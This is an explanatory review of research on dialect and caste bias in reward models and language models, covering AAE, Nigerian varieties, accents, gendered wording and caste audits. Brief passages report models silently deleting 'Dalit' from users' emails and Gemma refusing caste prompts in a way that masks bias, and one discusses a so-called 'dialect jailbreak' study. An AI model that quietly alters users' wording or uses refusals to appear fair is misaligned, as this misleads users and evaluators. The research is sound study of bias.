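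With 1,200 problems per reward model, the average gap differed significantly from zero for eight of the ten. Five of these gave higher scores after the SAE question and three after the AAE question. For every reward model, the gap also changed direction between at least two types of problem. Averaged over all ten, it was +0.43 for algorithm problems, +0.04 for maths (not significant), −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. The effects were small, with Cohen's *d* of at most 0.25.

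Yang concludes that these preferences are too unstable to correct dialect gaps left over from pretraining. A simpler reason for the instability may be that Bradley–Terry training only compares answers to the same prompt, so it does not fix how high the scores for one prompt should be relative to those for another. The gap Yang measured is a difference between prompts, so it could drift in either direction without making the reward model worse at ranking answers to the same prompt. For the same reason, it should have little effect on a language model trained with these scores. It would matter if a developer compared scores across prompts, for example to decide which conversations to keep as training data. Adding a wrong answer to each problem could show whether the reward models distinguish right answers from wrong ones less reliably after an AAE question.

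In a second experiment, Yang scored single words and word fragments as answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word or subword. Each answer appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", or only in SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The dialect fragments scored higher on average, with an effect size of 0.27. The largest of a few exceptions was a Skywork reward model that clearly favoured SAE fragments over those from Indian English.

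Yang takes this to mean that reward models do not penalise dialect words as such, and that any penalty arises in context. But the words in the two lists are not translations of each other. "Calculate" is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a reward model could give it a low score for that reason alone. Still, the experiment makes it less likely that reward models penalise dialect simply by reacting to particular words.

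Yang trained no models, so the study cannot show at which stage a difference arises or what causes it. The two most likely sources are the people who label the data and the language model that a reward model is built from.

### Raters' attitudes to AAE

Most evidence about how raters respond to AAE comes from an older task, labelling tweets as toxic. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets. Tweets that looked more like AAE were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). A classifier trained on the first collection flagged 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber,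 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections.

These figures alone do not prove that the raters were unfair, because the AAE tweets in a collection might contain more insults. Sap, Card and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets, in which some raters saw a tweet's likely dialect and a reminder that dialect can indicate the writer's race. On a scale from 0 to 1 for being offensive to anyone, raters without this information gave AAE tweets an average of 0.55, while raters who had it gave 0.44. The tweets were the same, so the difference must come from the raters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, likewise attributes part of the problem to the labelling rather than the text.

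In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied which raters are more likely to judge posts in African American English (AAE) offensive or racist. When 173 raters judged 571 posts, conservative raters found AAE posts more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did, and raters with traditionalist views found them more offensive. When a larger group of 641 people rated only 15 posts, racist beliefs correlated very weakly (0.089) with rating AAE posts as racist. White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. Recruiting more Black raters might therefore remove less of this bias than telling all raters about the dialect.

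These results don't apply directly to reward models, because toxicity raters judge what someone wrote, whereas preference raters judge a chatbot's answers, which are almost always in SAE. Kou and colleagues found that even when a prompt looks like AAE, the two answers usually contain equal amounts of the dialect. A rater who dislikes AAE therefore usually can't choose an answer with less of it. Attitudes to AAE could still affect the reward model indirectly, for example if raters reward formal spelling and the model then treats AAE as informal or careless. When another language model compares the answers, its treatment of dialect replaces the raters' attitudes.

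Mire and colleagues also found little AAE in the data used to train the reward models they tested. In the public datasets used for 13 of the 17 models, the classifier's average AAE probability was between 0.05 and 0.08. They suggest that this shortage partly explains the loss of accuracy, but the range is too narrow to show whether reward models trained on more AAE do better.

### What a reward model inherits from pretraining

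If preference data contain hardly any AAE, a reward model's treatment of the dialect must come largely from the language model it started as. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether values are inherited this way by having ten leading reward models score one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models that started from Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", while those that started from Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The word probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way.

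The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. When they varied the size of another dataset, about 100,000 comparisons were enough to remove most of the gap. But reward models that started from Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons, and a Llama and Gemma pair that another team had trained by a different method showed a large gap after more than 630,000.

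This is good evidence that the starting model shapes a reward model's scores, because the researchers controlled everything else. They did not test dialect, but the result resembles the two-weight example, where the dialect weight keeps its starting value. Ordinary comparisons probably involve achievement and relationships far more often than dialect, so an inherited treatment of AAE may be harder to overwrite than inherited preferences on those topics.

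Two of Yang's reward models fit this explanation. Both are 8-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI, but one started from the base version of Llama 3.1 and the other from the chat version. The first scored answers 0.41 higher after SAE questions than after AAE questions, while the second scored them 0.19 higher after AAE questions. Yang reads the reversal as evidence against a fixed bias inherited from pretraining. The reversal is still compatible with a bias inherited from the starting checkpoint, which includes whatever SFT and preference tuning had already changed.

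If the reward model and the language model it trains come from similar pretrained models, the reward model could also share the language model's prejudices and fail to penalise them. Christian and colleagues make the related point that the penalty for drifting from the starting model preserves that model's biases, while the reward model adds biases it has inherited.

Clear evidence shows that language models process AAE differently before any reward training. In Yang's nine base models, prediction error averaged 0.56 nats (natural-log units) higher on AAE problems than on their SAE versions, so the models gave each piece of AAE text a probability about 43% lower on average. Yang also compared parameter changes, using a score where 1 means the same direction. Matching SAE and AAE problems scored 0.35, while unrelated SAE problems scored 0.57. Deleting 15% of the characters from an SAE problem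 gave 0.36, about the same as changing its dialect. The unrelated problems came from the same benchmark and may share a style, which could raise their score, but the comparison with deleted characters does not depend on them.

The way models split text into fragments before processing it does not fully explain the difference either. Yang forced nine chat models to read the text one character at a time. A simple classifier could still tell the dialect from their internal states with at least 86% accuracy. The gap in problem-solving accuracy grew in five models and shrank in four.

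*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) parallels the steering result and suggests that a default to SAE is common among language models but not inevitable. For all six models in the study, SAE continuations were more predictable than AAE ones, even after a passage in AAE. The results were less uniform when the models had to choose between two continuations. After AAE text, Phi-4 chose the SAE continuation 59.9% of the time, whereas Gemma 3 chose the AAE one 63.4% of the time.

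### How a small gap in scores can grow

Small effects in a reward model can become large in the language model trained on it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the formula for the trained model to biased scores. A bias that raises one answer's score relative to another's by Δ*r* multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by exp(Δ*r*/*β*).

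In an invented example, a reward model scores an SAE answer 0.2 above an AAE answer with the same content. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap means raters would choose the SAE answer 55% of the time. The table shows what happens if the starting model can give only these two answers and is equally likely to give either.

| Penalty weight *β* | Odds multiplied by | Share of SAE answers after training |
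|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.02 | about 22,000 | over 99.9% |

With a *β* of 0.1, a preference that raters would barely notice in themselves becomes a ratio of more than seven to one. These results assume an ideal optimum that real training may not reach, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that researchers must measure the actual effect. The effect of a score gap also depends on the scale of the scores. In Yang's ten reward models, the standard deviation of the scores for single fragments ranged from 0.06 to 3.97, so a gap of 0.2 would be very large for one model and trivial for another. The effect sizes that Mire and colleagues report therefore cannot go directly into the formula.

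Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that many raters share. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from raters who are 15 points more likely than the rest to choose SAE wording. If the other raters split evenly, the overall share choosing SAE rises from 50% to 53%, however many labels there are. The reward model's scores for the two wordings then differ by about 0.12, which at a *β* of 0.1 multiplies the odds of SAE wording by 3.3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk developed this argument for raters under stress and did not test it on data, but the arithmetic also applies to attitudes about dialect.

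A reward model's bias can also fail to reach the language model. Ryan and colleagues found this with the Starling reward model's ranking of countries, a subject apparently missing from the training prompts. Unlike a view about countries, a preference for SAE wording can affect the answer to any prompt. But a model that already writes almost entirely in SAE after supervised fine-tuning produces few AAE answers for the reward model to mark down, so this preference may have little further effect.

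Errors in judging answers to AAE questions are more like the country case. They can affect reinforcement learning directly only when the training prompts include AAE, and such prompts are rare. Adding more AAE prompts would train the language model on the dialect, but also on any errors the reward model makes in judging the answers. A developer would first need to check the reward model on AAE prompts.

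## How finished models treat speakers of different dialects

Auditors give a finished model the same task in several dialects and compare the results. If the model treats some speakers worse, whatever feedback training the developer did has not removed the bias. Without an earlier version of the model for comparison, auditors cannot tell whether that training caused the bias, reduced it or left it unchanged. Yang found dialect gaps throughout the training pipeline, so a gap in the finished model could have started at any stage. The developers of most commercial models do not release earlier checkpoints, so outside researchers can test only the finished versions.

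### Judgements of tenants, neighbours and roommates

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* (2026), by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University, tests ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on judgements about housing. It applies matched guise probing to 260 groups of sentences. Each group expresses one meaning in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. In an interview for Smith's *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (2026), Abdullah said they chose housing partly because of telephone experiments in the United States, in which landlords gave callers who sounded Black fewer viewings and less information, often before anyone had asked about their income.

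Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. No prompt mentioned race. The models judged each writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate, so the researchers could check whether the bias changes as the relationship becomes closer. For each judgement, they measured how strongly the model associated the writer with adjectives such as "reliable" and "trustworthy", or "shady" and "corrupt".

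The Nigerian varieties are there to separate race from prestige. Most earlier work compared only SAE with AAE, which differ in both respects.

| Variety | Speakers mostly Black | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | No | High |
| Nigerian Standard English | Yes | High in Nigeria |
| African American English | Yes | Low |
| Nigerian Pidgin | Yes | Low |

If race drives the bias, the models should rate writers of Nigerian Standard English lower than writers of SAE. If prestige drives it, they should rate writers of Pidgin lower than writers of Nigerian Standard English. However, the first comparison also changes the writer's nationality, and the second could partly reflect how little Pidgin was in the training data. The design also cannot show whether low prestige harms Black speakers more than white ones, because it lacks a low-prestige variety whose speakers are mostly white,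 such as the Appalachian English that Hofmann and colleagues used.

A model trained mostly on American and British text may rate a variety of English poorly even if that variety has prestige in its own country. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba gave GPT-4 news texts in Standard English and in Nigerian English, the variety used by Nigeria's educated elite and national media. GPT-4 rated the Nigerian versions as less professional on a scale from 1 to 10 and called some local features errors. When asked to rewrite the texts, it removed those features. But there were only four pairs of texts. Even if all four favoured the same variety, that would happen by chance one time in eight, so the experiment is weak evidence about Nigerian English in general.

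Orji argues that any difference in how a model treats the four versions of a sentence must come from the dialect, because the meaning is the same. This is true only if the translations are exact. Even then, some of the difference between SAE and Pidgin could be a reaction to unfamiliar text, as with the randomly corrupted tweets that Hofmann and colleagues tested, rather than to who speaks the dialect.

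The study produced more than half a million scores, but they provide less evidence than that number suggests because scores for the same sentence and model tend to rise and fall together. Ten models, 260 sentence groups, four varieties and three relationships make 31,200 combinations, each with about 16 scores or more. How well the result generalizes depends mainly on the 260 groups for other sentences and on the ten models for other models. With this much data, even a very small difference could be statistically significant, so the size of a gap matters more than its p-value.

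### Stating an identity and writing in a dialect

Haq and Saldías found that two open models refused less often when a user wrote in AAE than when he said he was Black. They took their prompts from BOLD, a bias test built from Wikipedia, using 2,219 sentence openings on gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". Both models completed each opening under six conditions, producing 26,628 answers in total. In three conditions, the user said he was a white, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user stated no identity and gave the instruction in SAE, AAE or Singlish.

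The models refused dialect instructions less often than SAE instructions and gave answers slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text, although the researchers had expected dialect speakers to get worse service. The answers to dialect instructions were also more negative in tone, especially about politics and religion.

The experiment does not show that a dangerous request would succeed more often in AAE, although Haq and Saldías call the drop in refusals a "dialect jailbreak" (a jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards). Most Wikipedia openings are harmless, so refusing to complete them protects nobody, and the lower refusal rate is better service. A more negative answer is not necessarily worse either, since an accurate completion of the sentence about anarchism has to mention criticism.

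The models may have reacted to the casual tone or the request for help in the AAE prompts rather than to the dialect. Each dialect had only one instruction, used with all 2,219 openings. The AAE instruction starts "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", while the SAE one only asks for a short response of one sentence. Adding more Wikipedia openings would not settle this, because they would all come with the same two instructions. A better test would use many instructions per dialect and include casual ones in SAE. The users who stated an identity also gave an occupation, which the dialect users did not, so the fairest comparison for race is between users who said they were Black and users who said they were white, whose prompts differ by one word.

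GPT-3.5 produced flattering descriptions when a prompt named a race but hostile ones when it quoted a dialect. Tests on German dialects, which more than 40% of people in Germany speak, found a different pattern. Researchers in Germany and the United States checked whether language models attribute the same traits to dialect speakers as people commonly do. They used text written in dialect and prompts that called someone a dialect speaker, and tested the models' word associations first, then their decisions about people. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, reports that stereotypes appeared in nearly all the tests and were stronger when the text carried a dialect label.

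A label therefore does not always make models cautious. Feedback training may have taught them to be careful about race, which raters in the United States often think of, but not about people who speak Bavarian. The German result would then be an example of overt bias that training did not reduce. This explanation is a guess, because the tests compared only finished models. It could be tested on open checkpoints, and would be supported if feedback training reduced bias about named races but not about named dialects.

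### Wording associated with women

Differences in wording can affect a model's answer even when they don't amount to a dialect. Katherine Van Koevering, Anjalie Field and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University asked GPT-4, Llama, Gemma and Mistral models for workplace emails, job applications and resignation letters. They then added features more common in women's writing to the requests, such as "maybe", "I think", "our team" and adjectives like "lovely". Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, reports that the models' texts became simpler and less formal, and that the difference was significant in all four.

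A model might be copying the user's style, so the researchers compared the complexity of each request with that of the answer. Van Koevering said that copying explained at most about a third of the difference, and usually much less. This check probably misses some copying, because a model could match a user's warmth or informality without matching sentence complexity. Some users who write "lovely" may also want a friendlier email.

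The wording of a request affected the emails, but adding a typical man's or woman's name had virtually no effect. This resembles the contrast between overt and covert bias. The models may have inferred the user's gender from the wording, but they could also respond to hedging in the same way whoever hedges, and women would still get less formal emails on average. Testing the same wording with an explicit statement that the user is a man would help to separate these explanations.

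Because simpler writing is not always worse, the researchers also asked an AI which of two texts was more authoritative and competent. It usually chose the one written in response to the request with features associated with men. But an AI judge may share the bias being studied, and colleagues or employers would be better judges of how such an email reflects on its sender.

### Accents in spoken conversations

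Voice chat makes covert cues harder to avoid. A person can switch to SAE when typing, but Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* that speech carries signs of identity that speakers cannot easily hide. Voice chat helps people who have trouble reading or typing, so they may have no convenient alternative.

The University of Washington tested models from Google and OpenAI as judges of interviews and tests. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that the models scored American and British speakers higher than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even though everyone read the same script. A fixed script rules out differences in what the speakers said, but not in pace, voice or recording quality, so an experiment like this needs several speakers for each accent. An accent should not change the assessment of an answer in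 a job interview, but an English speaking test may legitimately assess pronunciation.

Other studies of speech models suggest that the effect of accent depends heavily on the task. *VIBE* (2026) measures how much a model's open-ended answers change with the speaker's accent. On recordings of 24 speakers, the average difference was 8.25 for requests for advice and 1.97 for reviews of job candidates. Models ranked similarly for bias on a second set of recordings, with a correlation of 0.76, so the differences between models are unlikely to be due to one particular set of voices. The measure records only how far answers differ, so a high value does not by itself mean that any particular group gets worse advice.

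Some results show almost no difference between speakers. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a language model compared groups of answers that models had given to speakers with six accents, and picked the best and worst in each group. If accent made no difference, each accent would score about 0.167. The scores ran from 0.151 to 0.184, and no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. When the researchers compared pairs of answers for respectfulness, 88% were ties.

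Averaging over models concealed some variation between them. On average, LFM2-Audio's answers were most helpful to Southern British speakers and least helpful to Eastern European speakers, with a gap of 0.59 points. The corresponding gap for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14. Polite answers can therefore still be less helpful to some speakers, which a rater looking for insults would miss.

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that accent had little effect on accuracy in multiple-choice questions. One of the Voxtral speech models answered between 78.75% and 80.5% correctly for American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered its accuracy by 1 to 5.25 points, so the order could matter more than the accent. The similar scores across accents are good evidence that the model understood all three about equally well. They do not rule out bias in advice or assessments,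 where there is no correct answer to constrain the model's response.

### Word probabilities and written answers

Abdullah told Smith that covert bias lies in a model's word probabilities rather than its final text, so ordinary output testing will miss it. Probabilities are a more sensitive measure. Suppose a model would approve 60% of applicants who write in SAE and 57% of equally good applicants who write in AAE. An auditor who can read the probabilities sees the gap directly. An auditor who sees only approvals and rejections would need about 4,200 decisions for each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

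A sensitive measure can detect differences in probabilities that may never affect anyone. Whether they cause harm depends on how a developer turns probabilities into decisions. A chatbot that always gives its most probable answer would approve both groups in this example. But if a landlord's software ranks applicants by the probability of "reliable", even a small gap could decide who gets the flat.

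Ordinary testing also catches more than Abdullah suggests. The refusals in Haq and Saldías's experiment, the emails in the Johns Hopkins study and GPT-4's ratings of Nigerian news are all finished outputs. Auditors could measure outputs and probabilities on the same prompts and check how often a difference in probabilities leads to a different answer. Kondapally and colleagues take a step towards this by asking for ratings on a scale instead of reading the probabilities of adjectives.

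### Translated and native text

Dialect text written by a program or a language model may imitate the dialect poorly. Haq and Saldías refined their instructions with a language model's help and checked them against descriptions of the dialects' grammar. They argue that letting native speakers write freely would introduce other differences in phrasing. They also say, reasonably, that their results concern signals of dialect and not natural speech.

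*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tries to keep the control while making the examples less artificial. It uses only examples that annotators found natural and for which the model's predictions were stable, to reduce the influence of translation errors. The models still preferred SAE continuations on these examples. However, the filter could affect the size of the measured bias, because the dialect may be most disruptive in the examples it removes.

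The same study found that grammar triggered the preference most strongly, especially negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Many working-class varieties of English also use negative concord, including some whose speakers are mostly white. Some of the apparent bias against AAE may therefore be bias against low-prestige grammar in general, a distinction that Abdullah and Orji's design addresses. Outside English, *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) examines bias against less prestigious dialects of Arabic.

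*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) collected writing by native speakers of ten varieties of English, obtained open-ended replies to it from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and had native speakers judge the replies. These judges can recognise condescension that an automatic measure would miss. But people writing naturally in different varieties also write about different things, so some differences in the replies may come from the content.

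Native speakers can also rewrite fixed questions in their dialect, which keeps the content the same and the dialect genuine. Speakers of African American English (AAE), some with a background in computer science, did this for seven standard tests of reasoning and programming. Almost all the widely used GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Phi models tested did worse on the AAE versions. This is strong evidence that the models serve AAE speakers less well, because each question has a correct answer and no one has to judge whether a response is respectful. However, the tests only measure how well models understand AAE, not what they assume about its speakers.

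*That Ain't Right* (2025) tested several models on equivalent questions in AAE and West African Pidgin English and reported a notable drop in accuracy for only one of the two. Auditing a model in one dialect is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle another.

### Imaginary decisions and real products

Most experiments on prejudice, like the imaginary trials, give the model almost no relevant evidence about the person. A real landlord would also see the applicant's income and references, which a biased model might interpret unfavourably too. Abdullah and Orji's results therefore cannot be used to predict how many rental applications a screening tool would reject.

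*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) comes closer to real use by testing Amazon Rufus, a public shopping assistant. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minoritised dialects of English, and typing errors made the problem worse. The audit tested the whole system, including the product search and any instructions that Amazon adds, so the lower quality cannot be attributed to the language model alone, let alone to its feedback training. The researchers also chose the questions, so the results do not show how often real customers get a worse answer.

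Researchers usually compare dialect and SAE prompts that are free of typing errors, but people make mistakes when they type. If those mistakes worsen a model's answers to dialect questions more than its answers to SAE questions, audits with error-free prompts will underestimate the gap that users experience.

### Evidence on the newest models

Few audits cover the most capable models. Researchers prefer open-weight models because they can see the probability of every word and repeat the experiment later, whereas companies restrict access to their best models and replace them often. The Johns Hopkins study used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and the two models that Haq and Saldías tested are small. Larger and newer models may understand dialects better, but that would not necessarily make them judge the speakers more fairly.

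*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tested versions of Gemini-flash and GPT-mini, the cheaper models of Google and OpenAI. The models could recognise features of AAE, particularly Gemini-flash when it reasoned before answering. But when they had to continue a conversation in AAE, they replied overwhelmingly in SAE. People clearly preferred GPT-mini's replies to those of the reasoning version of Gemini-flash, so being better at identifying the dialect did not lead to better conversation.

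Replying in SAE is not always unfair, because some AAE speakers distrust a chatbot that imitates their dialect. The researchers object that a model should respond to the context without special instructions. More specific prompts mostly improved recognition of dialect features, and a user could similarly ask for replies in AAE, but AAE speakers would then have to do extra work for a service that SAE speakers get automatically.

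Clear null results are also rare, and most of those above come from speech models. Journals and conferences tend to favour positive findings, so there may be unpublished audits that found no dialect bias. Published audits differ so much in their tasks and measures that nobody can combine them into a single estimate of how common the bias is. Repeating one fixed set of prompts, written by native speakers of each dialect, on every new model would better show whether dialect bias is falling, though it would not identify which part of training was responsible.

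## Biases on topics and groups that raters were not asked about

A model can also be biased about a subject, even when the whole conversation is in Standard American English. The biases that developers already measure partly determine which groups come up in the feedback.

### The groups that standard tests cover

BBQ, one of the most widely used bias tests, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In one item, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is which teacher is good. Half of the questions are ambiguous like this one, and the correct answer is an option such as "not answerable". The other half, the disambiguated questions, add a fact that determines the answer, for example that the female teacher has bad reviews.

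The test has nine categories. The largest are race or ethnicity (6,880 questions), socioeconomic status (6,864) and gender identity (5,672), according to *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026). Age, nationality, physical appearance, disability and religion follow, and sexual orientation is the smallest, with 864. The original version of CrowS-Pairs has the same nine categories. StereoSet has only four, and they are very uneven in size. The subset used in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) has 976 items on race, 827 on professions, 242 on gender and 78 on religion.

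None of the three tests has a category for caste, which affects millions of people in South Asia and in diaspora communities. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues observe in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* that research has concentrated on identities that matter most in the Global North, such as race and gender. In *FairI Tales*, Nawale, Khan and colleagues built a test for India alone that covers more than 1,800 topics and 85 identity groups, including castes, religions, regions and tribes.

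Developers report their own tests in the system cards they publish with new models. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 lists an evaluation called "First-Person Fairness", which measures whether a chatbot's answers vary with who the user seems to be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on difficult conversations based on real use. The company selected these because its existing models were not yet handling them well, so a bias can enter this kind of test only after somebody has noticed it.

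Public pressure also affects what developers measure. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than its earlier models. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) notes that politicians from both major US parties had been demanding proof that models were unbiased, and that a July executive order had targeted "woke" AI in government.

### Caste bias in finished models

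Caste is a social hierarchy in which people inherit their rank. Brahmins traditionally stand at the top. Dalits, whom other castes historically treated as untouchable, still face discrimination and violence. Caste is a useful test of the coverage problem because it matters a great deal to many users but seldom appears in developers' tests.

*Indian-BhED* (Khandelwal, Tonneau et al., 2023) tested whether models prefer stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences about caste and religion in India. GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and GPT-3.5 preferred the stereotype in 63–79% of the caste sentences and 69–72% of the religious ones, where a model with no preference would score about 50%. Most of the models in the study preferred these stereotypes more strongly than those about gender and race. GPT-3.5, the only one of the three trained with human feedback, still preferred the stereotypes, but it also differs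 from GPT-2 in size and pretraining data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback training.

More recent models show a similar contrast between caste and gender. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested 11 models on questions that hint at a person's group through associated characteristics instead of naming it. Of all the categories, bias scores were highest for caste and lowest for gender, where several models scored near zero. The table gives scores for ambiguous questions about caste, and a score of zero means no lean towards the stereotype.

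| Model | How the question conveys caste | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, average | Hinted | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (highest) | Hinted | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (lowest open-weight model) | Hinted | 0.49 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Hinted | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Hinted | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Named | 0.48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Named | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Named | 0.39 |

The models in the last three rows were clearly biased even when the question named the caste, so they seem to lack the overt caution that GPT-3.5 showed about race. On disambiguated questions that only hinted at the caste, the scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14. So the models relied on stereotypes mostly when they had no better information, much as models did in Hofmann and colleagues' imaginary trials.

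Researchers at the University of Washington also found more bias about caste than about race. Seven of the eight models they tested produced a significant amount of biased text in conversations about the two subjects. The open-source models did far worse than two ChatGPT models. In both studies, the commercial models had less caste bias, but neither study shows whether their developers trained them on caste or whether a more general caution carried over to caste.

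*IndiCASA* (2025), which measures bias in an Indian context by a different method, gives more mixed results. Higher scores mean more stereotyped output, and caste scores ranged from 17.1 for Gemma 3 1B to 32.5 for Phi-3.5-mini. Phi-3.5-mini scored slightly higher on gender (33.0) and disability (35.1) than on caste. BBQ covers both gender and disability, so a category's inclusion in standard tests does not guarantee low bias. The ranking of groups also depends on the test, so a high caste score on one benchmark does not show that caste is the worst case everywhere.

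### The 2025 investigation and a later audit

An investigation in MIT Technology Review brought the problem to a wider public in October 2025. Its Italian version, *OpenAI è molto popolare in India* (Christopher, 2025), reported that caste prejudice pervades OpenAI's models, although India is the company's second-largest market. The investigation used the Indian-BhED sentences, on which GPT-3.5 had done badly two years earlier.

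The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) gives examples from GPT-5. The model often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit", and when asked who is clever, it overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin". The second answer is stronger evidence of prejudice because it can't be defended as a description of fact. The first could be a crude description of who does the job, since discrimination has forced many Dalits into sanitation work, but it is still harmful if a model presents this as natural.

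David Sathuluri, the researcher and policy advocate who wrote the article, gave the same prompts to Grok, Gemini and Claude. None of them suggested a Dalit surname for the most intelligent engineer in an office or the head of a research lab. They tended to use names such as Amit Sharma, which suggest a dominant caste. Sathuluri also asked who does "manual scavenging", the removal of human waste by hand. India outlawed this work decades ago, and employers have mostly imposed it on Dalits. Gemini and Claude gave the names Kabir Verma and Ramesh Kumar. Grok gave Ramesh Valmiki, whose surname is linked to communities forced into this work. No model refused or pointed out that the practice is discriminatory.

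The models also treated successful people differently according to their surnames. When asked about an entrepreneur called Sunita Kamble, whose surname suggests a Dalit background, Gemini described the founder of a sustainable packaging company that gave opportunities to marginalised women. When the surname was Sharma, it described the founder of a venture-backed health technology company who had appeared on several "30 Under 30" lists. Both descriptions are complimentary, so a rater who saw only one would have no reason to mark it down, just as with a lukewarm assessment of an AAE writer.

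Some of the edits removed any mention of caste. When Gemini polished an email that began "My name is Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher", it deleted "Dalit". It also replaced "Dalit doctor" with a description of a resident who treats marginalised communities. Claude deleted the word from one person's biography but kept it in another's. Grok usually kept it. Many Dalits choose the word as a political identity, so deleting it is not neutral. A model might do this because it has learned that mentioning a disadvantaged group is risky, or because professional biographies rarely mention caste.

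The audit is weaker evidence than the benchmarks because it reports individual answers, not rates, and omits how many times each prompt was run. Claude's inconsistent treatment of "Dalit" shows how much one answer can depend on chance or small details of the prompt. The audit also left out OpenAI's models, so it does not show whether they improved after the investigation.

A month after the investigation, OpenAI released a test of how well models understand Indian culture, with questions in 12 languages and 10 areas of knowledge (*Introducing IndQA*, 2025). The test addresses a shortage of tests outside English, but it doesn't measure fairness, since a model could explain the caste system accurately and still assume that the cleverest person in a group is a Brahmin.

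### Inferring a gap in the feedback from a model's behaviour

The main laboratories do not publish their preference data, so when these models show caste bias, outside researchers usually infer from the bias itself that raters never saw questions about caste. This inference is uncertain because different training histories can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose a finished model chooses "Brahmin" over "Dalit" for "clever" 75% of the time. It may have started at 75% and been trained on no comparisons about caste. Or it may have started at 90% and been trained on some, which reduced the odds from 9:1 to 3:1. The audit result is the same, but the developer's next step should be different. Raters need to be given comparisons about caste in the first case, while in the second the comparisons they already judged were too few, too weak or about the wrong kind of answer.

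Comparing groups within one model is more informative, because the model's training is held constant. In *ImplicitBBQ*, scores are low for gender and high for caste, as one would expect if feedback covered gender much better. But pretraining could produce the same ranking. Caste has tied people to particular occupations for centuries, so pretraining text may link caste to jobs and status more closely than it links gender to them. The hints for caste may also be easier to recognise than those for gender.

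Refusals are just as hard to interpret. *IndiCASA* reports that Gemma models often refused prompts that mentioned caste or religion directly, and infers that Google had trained them to avoid sensitive identities. If so, at least one developer's training did reach caste. But the models could also have learned to refuse prompts about race or religion and generalised to caste without seeing an example. Refusals also leave a bias test with fewer answers to score, so they can make a model look fairer without changing its underlying associations.

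Researchers could reduce this uncertainty with an open model by searching its published preference dataset for caste names and surnames, then testing the model immediately before and after preference tuning. The case for a coverage gap would be much stronger if the dataset contained many comparisons about gender and none about caste, and tuning reduced the model's gender bias but left its caste bias unchanged.

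### Training on gender and testing on other groups

When researchers train a model on one group and test it on others, they don't have to guess about the training data. Paraschou and colleagues used DPO to reduce gender bias in the chat models Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They turned 3,847 of BBQ's gender questions into 7,694 preference pairs, each with the correct answer chosen and a wrong answer rejected. They then tested the models on the remaining gender questions and on all the other categories. They kept questions about transgender people out of the training and tested the models on them separately.

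Overall accuracy rose for all three models in every category, including the categories that the training had left out. The results for ambiguous questions alone were less favourable. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Category | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (new questions) | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 |
| Race or ethnicity | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
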